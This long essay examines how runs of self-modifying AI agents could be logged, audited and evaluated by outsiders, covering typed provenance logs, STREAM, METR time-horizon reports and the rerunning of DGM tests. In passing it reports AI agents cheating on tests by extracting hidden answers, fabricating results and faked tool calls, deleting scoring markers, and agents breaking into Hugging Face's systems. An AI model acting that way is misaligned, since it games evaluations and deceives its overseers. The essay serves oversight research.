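The third test asked agents to improve on existing solutions to five RE-Bench tasks. The agents with records of earlier failures made useful progress sooner on all five and finished ahead on three. On one of the other two, the agent without the records found a way to compress the input that wasn't in them, while the agent with the records stuck to a design recommended there. Records of old failures can apparently narrow a capable agent's search. This is a reason to be careful about giving them to the next agent, but not a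 reason to withhold them from people who want to check a result.

### Who would read it all

The obvious objection is that nobody will read these files. Most NeurIPS reviewers who noted that a paper came with code didn't open it, and logs are much longer than code. A single round of *HarnessX* on GAIA produces about 10 million tokens of raw traces. A team could publish everything and still be confident that nobody would notice an awkward detail.

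Software can read the traces, though. HarnessX already depends on a language model to condense them before it plans its next edit. An example from biology shows what an automated auditor can find. In *Discover, Falsify, Revise*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that design programs to predict how cells respond to chemical compounds. For each candidate program, the system saved its parent, source code, repairs, trained model and costs. On held-out data, the selected program's predictions had a correlation of 0.3153 with the real responses. A program given only the profile of untreated cells, with no information about the compound, reached 0.3142.

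An automated check of the source code found the reason: the component that was supposed to use the compound could not pass on any information about it. When Li and colleagues then swapped the compounds in the data for others, the selected program's predictions didn't change, a problem its score had not revealed.

Reading the code did not always show how a candidate behaved. One of 48 sampled candidates had a working path for the compound in its source but still ignored it, which only the swap test revealed. Auditors therefore need files they can still run, including the trained model or the agent's environment, as well as searchable text.

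Liu and colleagues propose a similar division of labour for reviewing their artifacts. Software would first check that every claim links to an experiment, then judge whether the evidence supports the claims, then run small versions of the main experiments without seeing the reported results. It would also tell human reviewers if the graph contained no dead ends, since their absence suggests that somebody removed them. The software's work needs checking too, because AI agents fabricated results in three of the 30 runs in the reproduction test.

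Automated reading considerably weakens the objection that whole run records are too long to read, and it should get cheaper. It is much less helpful for identifying human interventions, because software logs its own activity as it runs but rarely records what people do to it.

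## The case for a typed log of events

Even with a complete run record, readers have to work out how the entries relate. A log may contain every call to a language model and still not show which agent version came from which, who accepted a version, or whether a person changed the rules partway through. *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory, 2026) makes this argument about AI agents that do research. It proposes a log in which every entry has a type and a few required fields, so that readers could find these relations by searching.

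One of their illustrations is a six-hour run in which an agent produces a paper. A conventional trace lists the calls and their durations, such as 8 minutes of ideation, 1 hour 42 minutes of coding and 3 hours 22 minutes of experiments, along with more than 800 further events. But if the experiments contradict a number in the finished paper, the trace has no entry for that claim and no link from it to the measurement.

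Teams can add such links themselves, for example by putting a parent's identifier in a file name or a commit message. Yin and colleagues accept that this works within one laboratory, but they object that each team invents its own conventions, so two teams could log every call and still be unable to run the same query on both logs. The file name `rejected_candidates.jsonl` in *HarnessX* is clear, but a program that looks for it would find nothing in another team's record.

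A language model could perhaps add the links afterwards. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, built software that copies a coding agent's session record and has a second agent link claims to their evidence. They demonstrate it on a data analysis and a coding task. Its advantage is that it works on ordinary sessions, with no changes to the agent under study. But the links are an interpretation, so Kim and colleagues keep them separate from the copied entries. A model also cannot recover a human command that nobody recorded.

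### The record types

In this vocabulary, an "individual" is any item someone might want to inspect, such as an agent version, and an "operator" is an event, not a person.

| Record | What it describes | Minimum fields |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | One version of one item: an agent, a test suite, an admission rule, a claim | Identifier, run, kind, creation time, and the content's location or hash (a fingerprint computed from it) |
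| Operator | An event that derives individuals from earlier ones, or acts on an existing record | Identifier, type, parents, children, stream, time |
| Fitness record | An evaluator's verdict on one individual | Individual, evaluator and its version, score or verdict, time |
| Evidence binding | A link between a claim and an item of evidence | Claim, evidence, location within it, value or rule extracted, role |
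| Archive event | A change in the archive's membership | Archive, member, add or remove, rule applied, time |
| Run and stream | One autonomous process, and one source of entries within it, such as a worker or a person's console | Run, stream, who or what started it, parent run if any |
| Steering command | An instruction from a person or another outside source | Identifier, issuer, target, type of instruction, reference to its effect |

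A separate record of lineage is unnecessary because software can compute it from the parents and children in the operator entries. Software can also reconstruct the archive's membership at any moment by replaying the additions and removals, because the log keeps the entry that added a version even after the search drops that version. For a run like the DGM's, where several iterations ran at once, a reader could work out which parents were available when the search chose one.

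A fitness record lists an agent version, its score, and the version of the evaluator that produced the score. If someone repairs the scoring script and tests an agent again, the log contains both scores, and a reader can see that the evaluator changed between them.

### Five integrity rules

Yin and colleagues add five rules for the log as a whole:

1. Every reference points to an earlier entry or to something marked as an external import.
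2. Derivation links never form a cycle among versions, even when the system modifies its own code, prompt or evaluator.
3. Every final claim has an evidence binding, a failed verification or an explicit "unsupported" status.
4. Every verdict names the evaluator's version and the individual it judged.
5. Redaction may hide an entry's content but must leave visible that the entry exists.

The second rule may seem impossible for a self-modifying agent to satisfy. If the graph has a single node for the agent, an edit the agent makes to itself is an arrow from that node back to itself. If the agent also rewrites its evaluator, which then judges the agent, there seems to be a longer loop.

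Both loops disappear when every node is a version. In Yin and colleagues' example, `agent_v2` edits its prompt and its evaluator's definition, which produces `agent_v3` and leaves the entry for `agent_v2` unchanged. The new evaluator can have its own entry, `eval_v2`, with `eval_v1` as its parent. A fitness record can then give `eval_v2`'s verdict on `agent_v3` without creating a loop, because a verdict isn't a derivation.

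The format requires each parent's entry to come before its children's entries, so derivations can't form a cycle. In a cycle, an individual would be its own ancestor, and its entry would have to come before itself.

After the edit, operators list `agent_v3` as "context", meaning that it took part in the work but is not a parent of the result. A reader can then find which agent version produced each result and whether the evaluator had changed before the search accepted it. The minimum fields for an operator don't include context, so a team should add it to avoid losing the link between results and agent versions.

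### A worked example

The following run is invented. Ana starts a search with 20 test tasks and a rule that admits a new version if it solves at least 12. Partway through, she lowers the threshold to 10. The table leaves out times and hashes to save space.

| No. | Record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run and stream | `run_1`, stream `search`, started by Ana |
| 2 | Run and stream | `run_1`, stream `console`, started by Ana |
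| 3 | Individual | `agent_0`, agent version (the seed), external import |
| 4 | Individual | `tests_1`, evaluator, external import |
| 5 | Individual | `rule_1`, admission rule: at least 12 tasks, external import |
| 6 | Fitness record | `agent_0`, judged by `tests_1`: 8 of 20 |
| 7 | Archive event | Add `agent_0`, as the seed |
| 8 | Individual | `agent_1`, agent version |
| 9 | Operator | `op_1`, modify: parent `agent_0`, child `agent_1`, stream `search` |
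| 10 | Fitness record | `agent_1`, judged by `tests_1`: 11 of 20 |
| 11 | Operator | `op_2`, reject: acts on `agent_1`, context `rule_1`, stream `search` |
| 12 | Individual | `rule_2`, admission rule: at least 10 tasks |
| 13 | Operator | `op_3`, revise: parent `rule_1`, child `rule_2`, stream `console` |
| 14 | Steering command | `cmd_1`, issued by Ana to stream `search`: change threshold, effect `op_3` |
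| 15 | Individual | `agent_2`, agent version |
| 16 | Operator | `op_4`, modify: parent `agent_0`, child `agent_2`, stream `search` |
| 17 | Fitness record | `agent_2`, judged by `tests_1`: 10 of 20 |
| 18 | Archive event | Add `agent_2`, under `rule_2` |
| 19 | Individual | `agent_3`, agent version |
| 20 | Operator | `op_5`, modify: parent `agent_2`, child `agent_3`, stream `search` |
| 21 | Fitness record | `agent_3`, judged by `tests_1`: 13 of 20 |
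| 22 | Archive event | Add `agent_3`, under `rule_2` |

Writing the entries out exposes some loose ends in the format. Yin and colleagues want rejections in the log, but an archive event can only add or remove a member, and `agent_1` never was one. Entry 11 therefore records the rejection as an operator. The order of entries also needs care. The first rule allows references only to earlier entries, so each new individual comes before the operator that names it as a child, and Ana's command comes after the operator that carried it out. (In Yin and colleagues' own short example, an operator names a claim whose entry is one line further down, which breaks the rule if one reads it strictly.)

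Three queries recover what a reader would want to know:

```
parents(v)   = the parents in the "modify" operator that has v as a child
ancestry(v)  = parents(v), plus the ancestry of each parent

discarded    = agent versions in run_1 that no archive event added

effect(c)    = the children of the operator that c names as its effect,
               plus every archive event that applied one of them as its rule
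```

The winner, `agent_3`, descends from `agent_0` through `agent_2`. The search discarded only `agent_1`, which had solved 11 tasks. That was more than `agent_2` solved, yet the search later kept `agent_2`.

`cmd_1` resulted in `rule_2` and the two admissions under it, entries 18 and 22. A reader can check both scores against the old threshold of 12. The winner would have passed with 13, but its parent would have failed with 10, so the winner's lineage depends on Ana's decision.

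A paper could truthfully report that the agent improved from 8 tasks to 13 without mentioning any of this. The full format would also record that sentence as an individual, with evidence bindings to entries 6 and 21.

The log can't show what would have happened if Ana had left the threshold alone. Another child of `agent_0` might also have solved 13 tasks. The log also doesn't show why she lowered the threshold, because the minimum fields for a steering command include neither a reason nor a time. The linked operator supplies the time, but a team should add a field for the reason, which an intervention log needs to be useful.

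### Existing standards

Yin and colleagues want their format to work alongside existing standards. W3C's *PROV-O* (2013) is a general vocabulary for describing where things came from, using entities, activities that use and generate them, and agents, which are the people, organizations or software responsible. The typed log fits this fairly easily, with individuals as entities, operators as activities, and streams or people as agents. PROV-O can also describe the members of a collection, but it has no general terms for scores, admission rules or human commands. Teams can define their own, but that brings back the problem of local conventions. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends the W3C model to the interactions of AI agents. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such work, agent records still need relations such as evidence and contradiction.

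An RO-Crate is a package of research files with a metadata file describing them and the people and software involved. *Provenance Run Crate*, one of the Workflow Run RO-Crate formats, sets out how to record each tool run in such a package and, optionally, the computing resources it used. *Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate* (2023) lists six workflow systems that had implemented this family of formats. The guidance for these formats is to leave out the action for any step that the software skipped because of a condition. If a DGM version failed its first tests, readers would have to infer from the missing actions which stages were skipped.

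OpenTelemetry is a standard for monitoring software. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation, such as a model call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which are still in development, have fields for the agent's version, the model and the number of tokens. The typed log doesn't require a field for compute, so a team would have to link the log's operators to spans to report compute per iteration. OpenTelemetry also has fields for an evaluation score and a pass or fail label. However, its fields for creating an agent don't include the version the agent came from.

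Git, the version-control system behind most published code, records the code's lineage by giving every saved state an identifier and linking it to its parents. It doesn't record scores, admissions or commands unless a team agrees on how to write them into commits, branches and tags. Yin and colleagues suggest that git could store the whole log if everyone used the same conventions.

### What remains unproven

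Yin and colleagues report no user study in their workshop position paper, but they describe the tests that would be needed. Independent auditors would try to recover the evidence for each claim from typed logs and from the best existing records. Reviewers would work with and without the logs, and researchers would measure how long they took to find unsupported claims and how often they agreed on what had gone wrong. Until someone runs such tests, it is plausible but unproven that typed logs save reviewers time.

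They call granularity the hardest open question. A log with an entry for every scratch file would be useless, but entries that are too coarse can hide important changes. If a log treats a DGM agent's whole repository as a single item, deleting the markers for made-up tool output looks like any other edit that raised the score. If the code that writes the markers has its own entry, a query for changes to the scoring would find the deletion, but someone has to recognize in advance that this code matters. One suggestion is to give most items only an identifier and a hash, and to record selected claims in more detail.

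A faithful log can also record scores from a bad evaluator. In the worked example, all 22 entries would still be correct if `tests_1` rewarded answers in a particular format. The fourth rule lets readers identify and examine the test that produced a score, but it doesn't improve the test.

### Implementations so far

The closest implementation to date appeared in October 2026. *RSIHub* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes shared software for running self-modifying agents and uses it for versions of four published methods, including Hyperagents. It doesn't cite Yin and colleagues, but its design is similar to theirs. The software saves each new agent version in git, tests a clean copy, and then writes an entry that links the version to its parent, the evaluator, the tasks, the score and the costs. It records the decision to accept or reject the version in a separate entry, which avoids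 the difficulty with entry 11 above.

Wang and colleagues also tested the record-keeping. They interrupted runs during edits and evaluations, and tried to alter the evaluator and forge results in the archive. They ran each of the seven scenarios 30 times on each of two benchmarks, and all 420 trials ended correctly. The framework's own work took about 0.02% of the time needed to produce and test a new version. This suggests that a typed log wouldn't slow a run down much, at least where model calls and tests take most of the time. The trials cover only failures and attacks that the developers thought of, and they didn't measure whether readers find the records useful.

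*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (May 2026) sorts the records of runs that evolve programs into six tables: runs, candidates, evaluations, parent-child links, the context given to the model, and the environment needed to repeat the tests. The paper's statistics on abandoned branches could not have been calculated without the full table of links. The scheme has no table for human commands.

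These formats aren't compatible. *From Procedural Skills to Strategy Genes* (2026) records a change and its test result in a single event with nine fields, where Yin and colleagues use at least two records. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), which describes a research assistant that logs each of its actions, cites a survey that found no shared scheme for what an agent run should record. Yin and colleagues have therefore added another format to the several that already exist. Its main advantage is that one query would work on everyone's logs, but that depends on other teams adopting it.

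The software in *K-Dense BYOK* compares the working folder before and after each command, because the text of a command doesn't show which files it changed. If a team also compared the folder after one command with the folder before the next, it could detect human interventions in which someone edited files by hand.

RSIHub could use something like this. If someone restarts a run and the software finds a half-finished edit, it stops until that person saves the edit or starts a repair. Some failed evaluations also need an explicit retry. Wang and colleagues describe no entry type for these actions, so a team would have to add the steering command itself.

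## The case for outside evaluators and published evaluation reports

The team that reports a result usually also keeps the typed log that the result depends on. It may also have good reasons not to publish everything. A company's harness can be a trade secret, and test tasks lose their value once future models train on them. An outside evaluator could help with both problems by reviewing the sensitive material in confidence, running its own tests and publishing a structured account of what it did and found. Readers would see less than the full run record, but they would no longer have to rely only on the team's account.

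Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, used a keynote to criticize the usual practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". AI developers partly agree. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, writes that outside assessments can confirm a company's claims, add independent methods and supply extra expertise.

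For a self-modifying run, confirmation would probably be the most useful of these. An evaluator could test the seed agent and the final agent on private tasks the search never used. This would reveal a drop like the one in the DGM's Polyglot score, even if the team hadn't looked for it.

### What STREAM covers

An evaluator's account is only useful if readers can tell how the test worked. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published in August 2025, sets out what readers need to know. They developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It is meant to help developers write up their tests and to help outsiders judge whether a write-up has enough detail.

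The first version covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, such as questions about how to fix a failed laboratory procedure. McCaslin and colleagues chose this area because experts have long studied chemical and biological misuse and seem to agree more on which capabilities would be dangerous. They think it would be fairly easy to extend the standard to other areas, including tests of whether a model could speed up AI development.

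The criteria fall into six categories:

- **Threat relevance:** the danger that the test concerns, the scores that would rule it in or out, and a sample question with an answer.
- **Test construction, grading and scoring:** the number and type of questions, the scoring method, the quality checks, and who or what graded the answers.
- **Model elicitation:** the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the methods used to get the model's best performance.
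- **Model performance:** typical or maximum scores, their uncertainty, the number of evaluation runs, and results under other conditions.
- **Baseline performance:** how people did on the same test, or another comparison if a human one isn't feasible.
- **Results interpretation:** the conclusions, the findings that would disprove them, any notable disagreements, and how long people had to consider the results before the model's release.

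At most 23 of the 28 criteria apply to any one test, because some are alternatives (for human and automatic grading, for example). The criteria concern only the reporting, so a developer could satisfy every criterion that applies by thoroughly describing a poor test.

STREAM also has a procedure for dangerous details. The developer leaves them out of the public report, shows them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publishes a statement from that body. The procedure doesn't include the legal duties or fixed levels of access found in some proposals for AI audits. A team that keeps its harness secret could follow the same procedure, though readers would learn only what the independent body chose to say about the harness.

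### How three model reports scored

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports dated from spring 2025, before STREAM existed. For most tests, two analysts scored each criterion separately, then settled disagreements with the third author. They also sent the results to the companies for comment.

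For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report partly or fully met the criterion, and for eight of those, at least one report fully met it. No report even partly met the other seven. Reports on individual tests did worse than this combined count. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The best result was 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

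One of the omissions obscured a difference between two models. OpenAI tested o3 and its predecessor o1 on a set of virology problems by asking them to pick the one correct answer from a list, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must find every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI disclosed that it used the single-answer format, and the recommendation came only after its report, so it was hardly concealing the difference. But a reader of the report couldn't have known that the easier format might hide an improvement.

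Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published too little to score. The results are more than a year old, and they can't show whether STREAM has changed anything, because the developers hadn't seen it when they wrote the reports. No report met the criterion on elicitation. This is the most worrying result for self-modifying runs, because the harness is the part they change, and much of what it does is elicitation.

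### What METR discloses

METR's published evaluations show what an outside evaluator reports in practice. METR is not a neutral example, because two of its staff co-wrote STREAM and, according to METR (2025), its staff also contributed to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations.

METR's main measure is the time horizon. It estimates how long each task in a set takes a skilled person, has a model attempt every task several times, and fits a curve for the chance of success:

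P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β controls how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

METR describes its procedure partly in general pages and partly in its reports on individual models. The main general page is *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR updates as it tests new models. A technical note from March (METR, 2026) covers the statistics. The fullest of the individual reports discussed here is from November 2025, on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In June 2026, METR (2026) published a much shorter post on GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI.

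| Item | General pages, 2026 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | About 230 | 170 | Names the task set, no number |
| Attempts per task | 6 on one page, "typically 8" on the other | No number, but 385 runs on two of the three groups of tasks | No number |
| Harness | Chosen for each model on a small set of practice tasks | METR's own, with a partial comparison to two others | METR's own |
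| Token budget | A limit, with no figure | 32 million per attempt | No figure |
| Cheating | Software and people flag runs, then several people review them | 14 runs re-scored as failures | Results under three treatments |

A reader of the June post can look up the number of tasks but not the token budget. The general pages also give conflicting numbers of attempts. The main page mentions about 1,000 runs, which fits six attempts at each of the 162 longer tasks, excluding 66 very short ones, but readers have to work this out themselves.

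The token budget matters because a model that ran out of tokens might have succeeded with more. In the November report, METR plotted the time horizon against tokens used and found only a modest benefit beyond 5 million tokens per attempt, so it could argue that the limit of 32 million hadn't held the model back. The June post doesn't include this evidence.

METR describes its access more thoroughly. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final model, a version without some of its safeguards, the model's unedited reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's own harness, and answers to a questionnaire. The November report also has a table of OpenAI's statements that METR relied on without verifying. One was that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically.

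Both reports open with a note that METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR understood informally that the review was meant to check for confidential information, and it says it didn't change its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat these evaluations as formal oversight. The note is valuable, but readers can see it only on reports that OpenAI approved.

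METR also publishes its corrections. A dated list on its main page includes the March 3, 2026 fix of a statistical mistake. The March note explains the mistake and its effect, which was to lower recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

### One test and three headline results

METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

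METR's standard practice is to count such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Leaving them out raised the estimate to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes raised it to over 270 hours. The highest estimate is more than 23 times the lowest, though all three come from the same attempts by the same model.

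Suppose, for example, that a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people about 20 hours. It solves three properly, fails four and cheats on three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if the evaluator drops the three cheating attempts and 60% if cheating counts as success. Only the last figure suggests a time horizon above 20 hours.

The effect is especially large when cheating affects the longest tasks, because those tasks determine where the curve crosses 50% for a strong model. Dropping the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of them. No task in the set takes a person more than 30 hours, so the two higher estimates lie well outside the range of the data. The same choice mattered much less in November 2025, when GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes with cheating counted as failure and 3 hours 50 minutes with it counted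 as success.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and benchmark scores from OpenAI. That may well be right, but the conclusion relies partly on numbers from the company being evaluated.

A report on a self-modifying run should also give its results under each treatment of cheating. The team should apply each treatment consistently to every version, since agents can learn to cheat as they change. If the seed never cheats and the final version often does, counting cheating as success would produce a gain even if the agent had become no better at the tasks. The headline result should count cheating as failure by default, because the usual claim is that the agent learned to do the work. The other results would show how much the measured gain depends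 on that choice.

Evaluation reports also need to cover how cheating was detected. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, software flagged 27 of 385 runs, and people confirmed 14 of the 27 as cheating. METR had also tested the software on known examples of cheating from other models, and it caught 95% of them. An agent that rewrites its own tools over many iterations may find ways to cheat that are unlike those examples, so an evaluator should check the software on later versions of the agent as well as on the seed.

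### Stating what an investigator saw

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is useful for how it describes its evidence.

The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of a message board the agents had used. They give the exact search that selected most of the transcripts. To estimate how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

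An evaluator could check a self-modifying run in the same way, by choosing agent versions at random and looking for the parent, the edit and the test results behind each. If the evaluator couldn't find these for one version in ten, readers would know roughly how complete the record was.

The investigators also list what they couldn't check. They could request data but had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, and they couldn't run the main model. They relied on OpenAI's statement that nobody had redacted the transcripts. The transcripts originally lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed the times and tested their method against 20 exact ones from OpenAI. Over 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had deliberately faked, and the investigators couldn't rule out subtler tampering.

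There was far too much material for people to read, so AI agents did much of the analysis. The investigators report that these agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. In one case, an agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft figure. Self-modifying runs can produce logs of similar length, so an evaluator who uses AI to read them should report which parts a person checked.

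OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from the scope and terms of the engagement. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. The investigators also knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. METR acknowledges that this concern, which would not appear in any contract, influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though the investigators stand by their conclusions.

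This access was generous but fell short of what METR thinks an investigation needs. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to be able to run every model involved in an incident, see complete transcripts or the environments needed to reconstruct events, and interview staff. For a self-modifying run, the equivalent would be permission to run any agent version, including discarded ones.

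### The norms of the government institutes

Several governments have set up institutes that test AI models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Singapore and the European Union. It began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, and in July 2026 it released guidance on automated evaluations. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) explains that automated evaluations use repeatable methods to score answers without direct human judgement, often with a language model as the grader. The guidance is for outside evaluators and organizations that assess models on behalf of governments and businesses.

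A series of posts by members of the network covers wider questions. The most relevant is the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which proposes that evaluators should disclose at least:

- the purpose of the test and the uses it applies to
- what they measured and how
- the model or system and its settings
- the limits and statistical uncertainty of the results
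- any conflicts of interest

The post favors openness by default but accepts withholding material when a dataset may contain dangerous information, when describing an attack may help people repeat it, or when published test questions may end up in training data. Evaluators can give more detail to governments and other trusted bodies than to the public, and the developer may need to see every weakness they found. Evaluators who withhold a dataset should still explain how they built and validated it.

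The most concrete advice is about uncertainty. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so another model with 87 correct answers may be no better. Many self-modifying runs score each version on a similar number of tasks, so a small gain between versions may not be a real improvement either.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the Canadian post as a case for maximum transparency balanced by selective disclosure. It also maintains Inspect, an open-source framework that saves a log of each evaluation with the model's messages, the scores and the tokens used. A team that tested every agent version with Inspect would get comparable logs, but it would still have to record which version came from which.

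In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a similar role within the standards agency NIST. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* reports that CAISI released a draft guide to automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, for public comment until March 31, 2026. According to NIST, the guide covers AI agents as well as language models and is mainly for technical staff who run evaluations. The Canadian post also links to a CAISI template for evaluation reports, but warns that rigid templates could encourage people to game them.

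NIST has started a separate program to test models on data their developers haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. This approach would suit a self-modifying run well. A government institute could keep a set of tasks private, test the seed agent and the final agent on them, and publish both scores with their uncertainty.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute argues that evaluators should test whole AI systems because people use applications, not bare models. This brings evaluation norms closer to what self-modifying runs need, but it still assumes that the system is finished before testing begins.

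### From a fixed system to one that changes

All these norms describe tests of a system that does not change during the evaluation. Much of what they require would still be useful for a self-modifying run, but each of the five kinds of information needs additions.

| Information | What carries over | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage | Exact version of the system tested | Its parent and the edit that produced it |
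| Human interventions | Dated notes on access, faults and corrections | What people did while the agent was changing |
| Discarded runs and versions | Number of attempts and treatment of excluded ones | Number of versions and runs started |
| Compute per iteration | Token budget, and scores at different levels of token use | Cost of producing and testing each version |
| Seed code | Description of the harness | The harness's full code at the start |

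The handling of the harness needs to change most. In an ordinary evaluation, the evaluator can choose the harness as part of the testing conditions. METR picks one for each model and adjusts it to fix spurious failures. For a self-modifying agent, such an adjustment would be a human edit to the code under test. The choice of harness can also have a large effect on results. METR estimated a time horizon of less than an hour for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with OpenAI's Codex harness and about 2 hours 40 minutes with its own, although the two sets of tasks weren't identical. An evaluator should therefore run both the seed and the final agent exactly as the team supplied them, and report any failures separately.

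METR's graph of performance against tokens used would work for self-modifying agents with almost no changes. If an evaluator drew one curve for the seed agent and another for the final version, readers could see whether the final version did better with the same number of tokens or only because it used more. The graph wouldn't include the resources used in the search that produced the final version, so the team would have to report those.

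The norms cover discarded work less fully. McCaslin and colleagues mention that some companies have tested several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks, but the STREAM checklist has no item for how many variants a developer tried. METR does tell readers not to treat its list of time horizons as a complete record, and names some recent models missing from it. A team could easily publish a similar list of the runs it started and didn't report.

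Evaluation reports contain something like an intervention log. The November report lists the dates on which METR received each version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It also records that METR learned on November 12 of a bug that might have affected the results, and that it collected most of the reported results after that date. These entries include a date, an event and an effect, which is most of what an intervention log needs. But they cover what happened during the evaluation. METR says on its main page that evaluations often need restarts because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing, and the page does not list those restarts.

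Time limits how much of a lineage an outsider could test. METR usually takes at least one to two weeks per evaluation, so it would need more than a year and a half to test all 81 versions of a run like the DGM's one after another. Later versions should be quicker, since part of that time goes on setting up access to a new model. Testing the seed, the final version and a few versions in between that the evaluator picks would be more realistic. If the team picked them, it could avoid versions whose scores had come from cheating or luck.

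Timing is a harder problem, because an evaluator who arrives after the run can retest saved versions but can't reconstruct a restart that nobody recorded. METR describes a related limit in its June post, saying it can't confirm from a standard pre-release test that a model hasn't learned to evade monitoring, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems. An evaluator who joined before the run started could record human interventions as they happened, but that would be a much larger commitment than testing a finished agent.

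## Can outsiders check a result from a published record?

Outsiders who arrive after a run can still learn a good deal from the files it left behind. Two teams have tested how much, using material that developers had already released. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, reran the tests behind the DGM's SWE-bench result. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, searched the code changes of five systems for edits that distort the running or scoring of an agent. (These are not the Ding and Wang teams from earlier sections.)

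### Rerunning the DGM's tests

An agent answers a SWE-bench task with a patch, which is a file of changes to the project's code. The DGM's released SWE-bench archive is about a gigabyte and holds the patches, test output and verdicts for 6,006 evaluations, each of which is one agent version's attempt at one task.

The archive covers 245 agent versions from three variants of the system: the full DGM, the control in which the seed agent made every edit, and a control that kept no archive and always modified its latest working version. If each variant ran for 80 iterations, 245 is roughly the total number of versions they generated, so the files seem to include versions that the search discarded.

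Anyone with these files can check the verdicts without paying for a language model, because the patches already exist and only the tests have to run again. Ding and colleagues needed 68.55 container-hours (one container running for one hour each), a small fraction of what the original run took.

They decided in advance to test whether rerunning the tests, or running them with very little processing power, would change which agent version came out best or the order of the three variants. They committed the protocol, the code and the list of evaluations before running any of them, and predicted that nothing would change. They also disclosed that they had read an assessment of an earlier pilot by a separate project, in which the verdicts of 194 evaluations of the DGM's best version had all stayed the same.

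The first check was regrading, which means running the grading program again on the saved test output. The new verdicts matched the old ones in 5,999 of 6,006 cases, or 99.88%. All seven mismatches were on one task from the Astropy project and occurred because the benchmark's maintainers had since revised the list of tests that a solution must pass. Regrading is quick, but it only checks the step from test output to verdict. It doesn't apply any patches, so it can't detect test output that came from the wrong patch.

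For the second check, Ding and colleagues applied the patches and ran the tests. They selected 1,929 evaluations from 15 agent versions: the eight DGM versions that had attempted the full set of about 200 tasks, and the top three versions of each variant, including ties. They ran each patch's tests six times, three with four processors and three with a quarter of a processor. Every run used a fresh container without network access.

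Ding and colleagues found one problem before they started. The DGM removes an agent's changes to test files before it grades a patch, but the stored patches still contained those changes, so anyone who applied them as stored would have tested a version that the DGM never graded. They noticed the mismatch by comparing file sizes and checksums (short codes computed from a file's contents), then rebuilt the filter so that the patch matched the graded one in all 6,006 cases. A team could spare outsiders this work by saving the exact patch it graded and labelling it as such.

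### The same winner, with some different verdicts

The test results were very stable across runs. Only two of the 1,929 evaluations gave mixed verdicts over the three runs at full power, and only those two changed at low power. Both belonged to a single task from the Sphinx project. Evaluations of the same task are not independent, so it is fairer to count one unstable task in 200, which gives a 95% upper bound of 2.35% on the share of unstable tasks.

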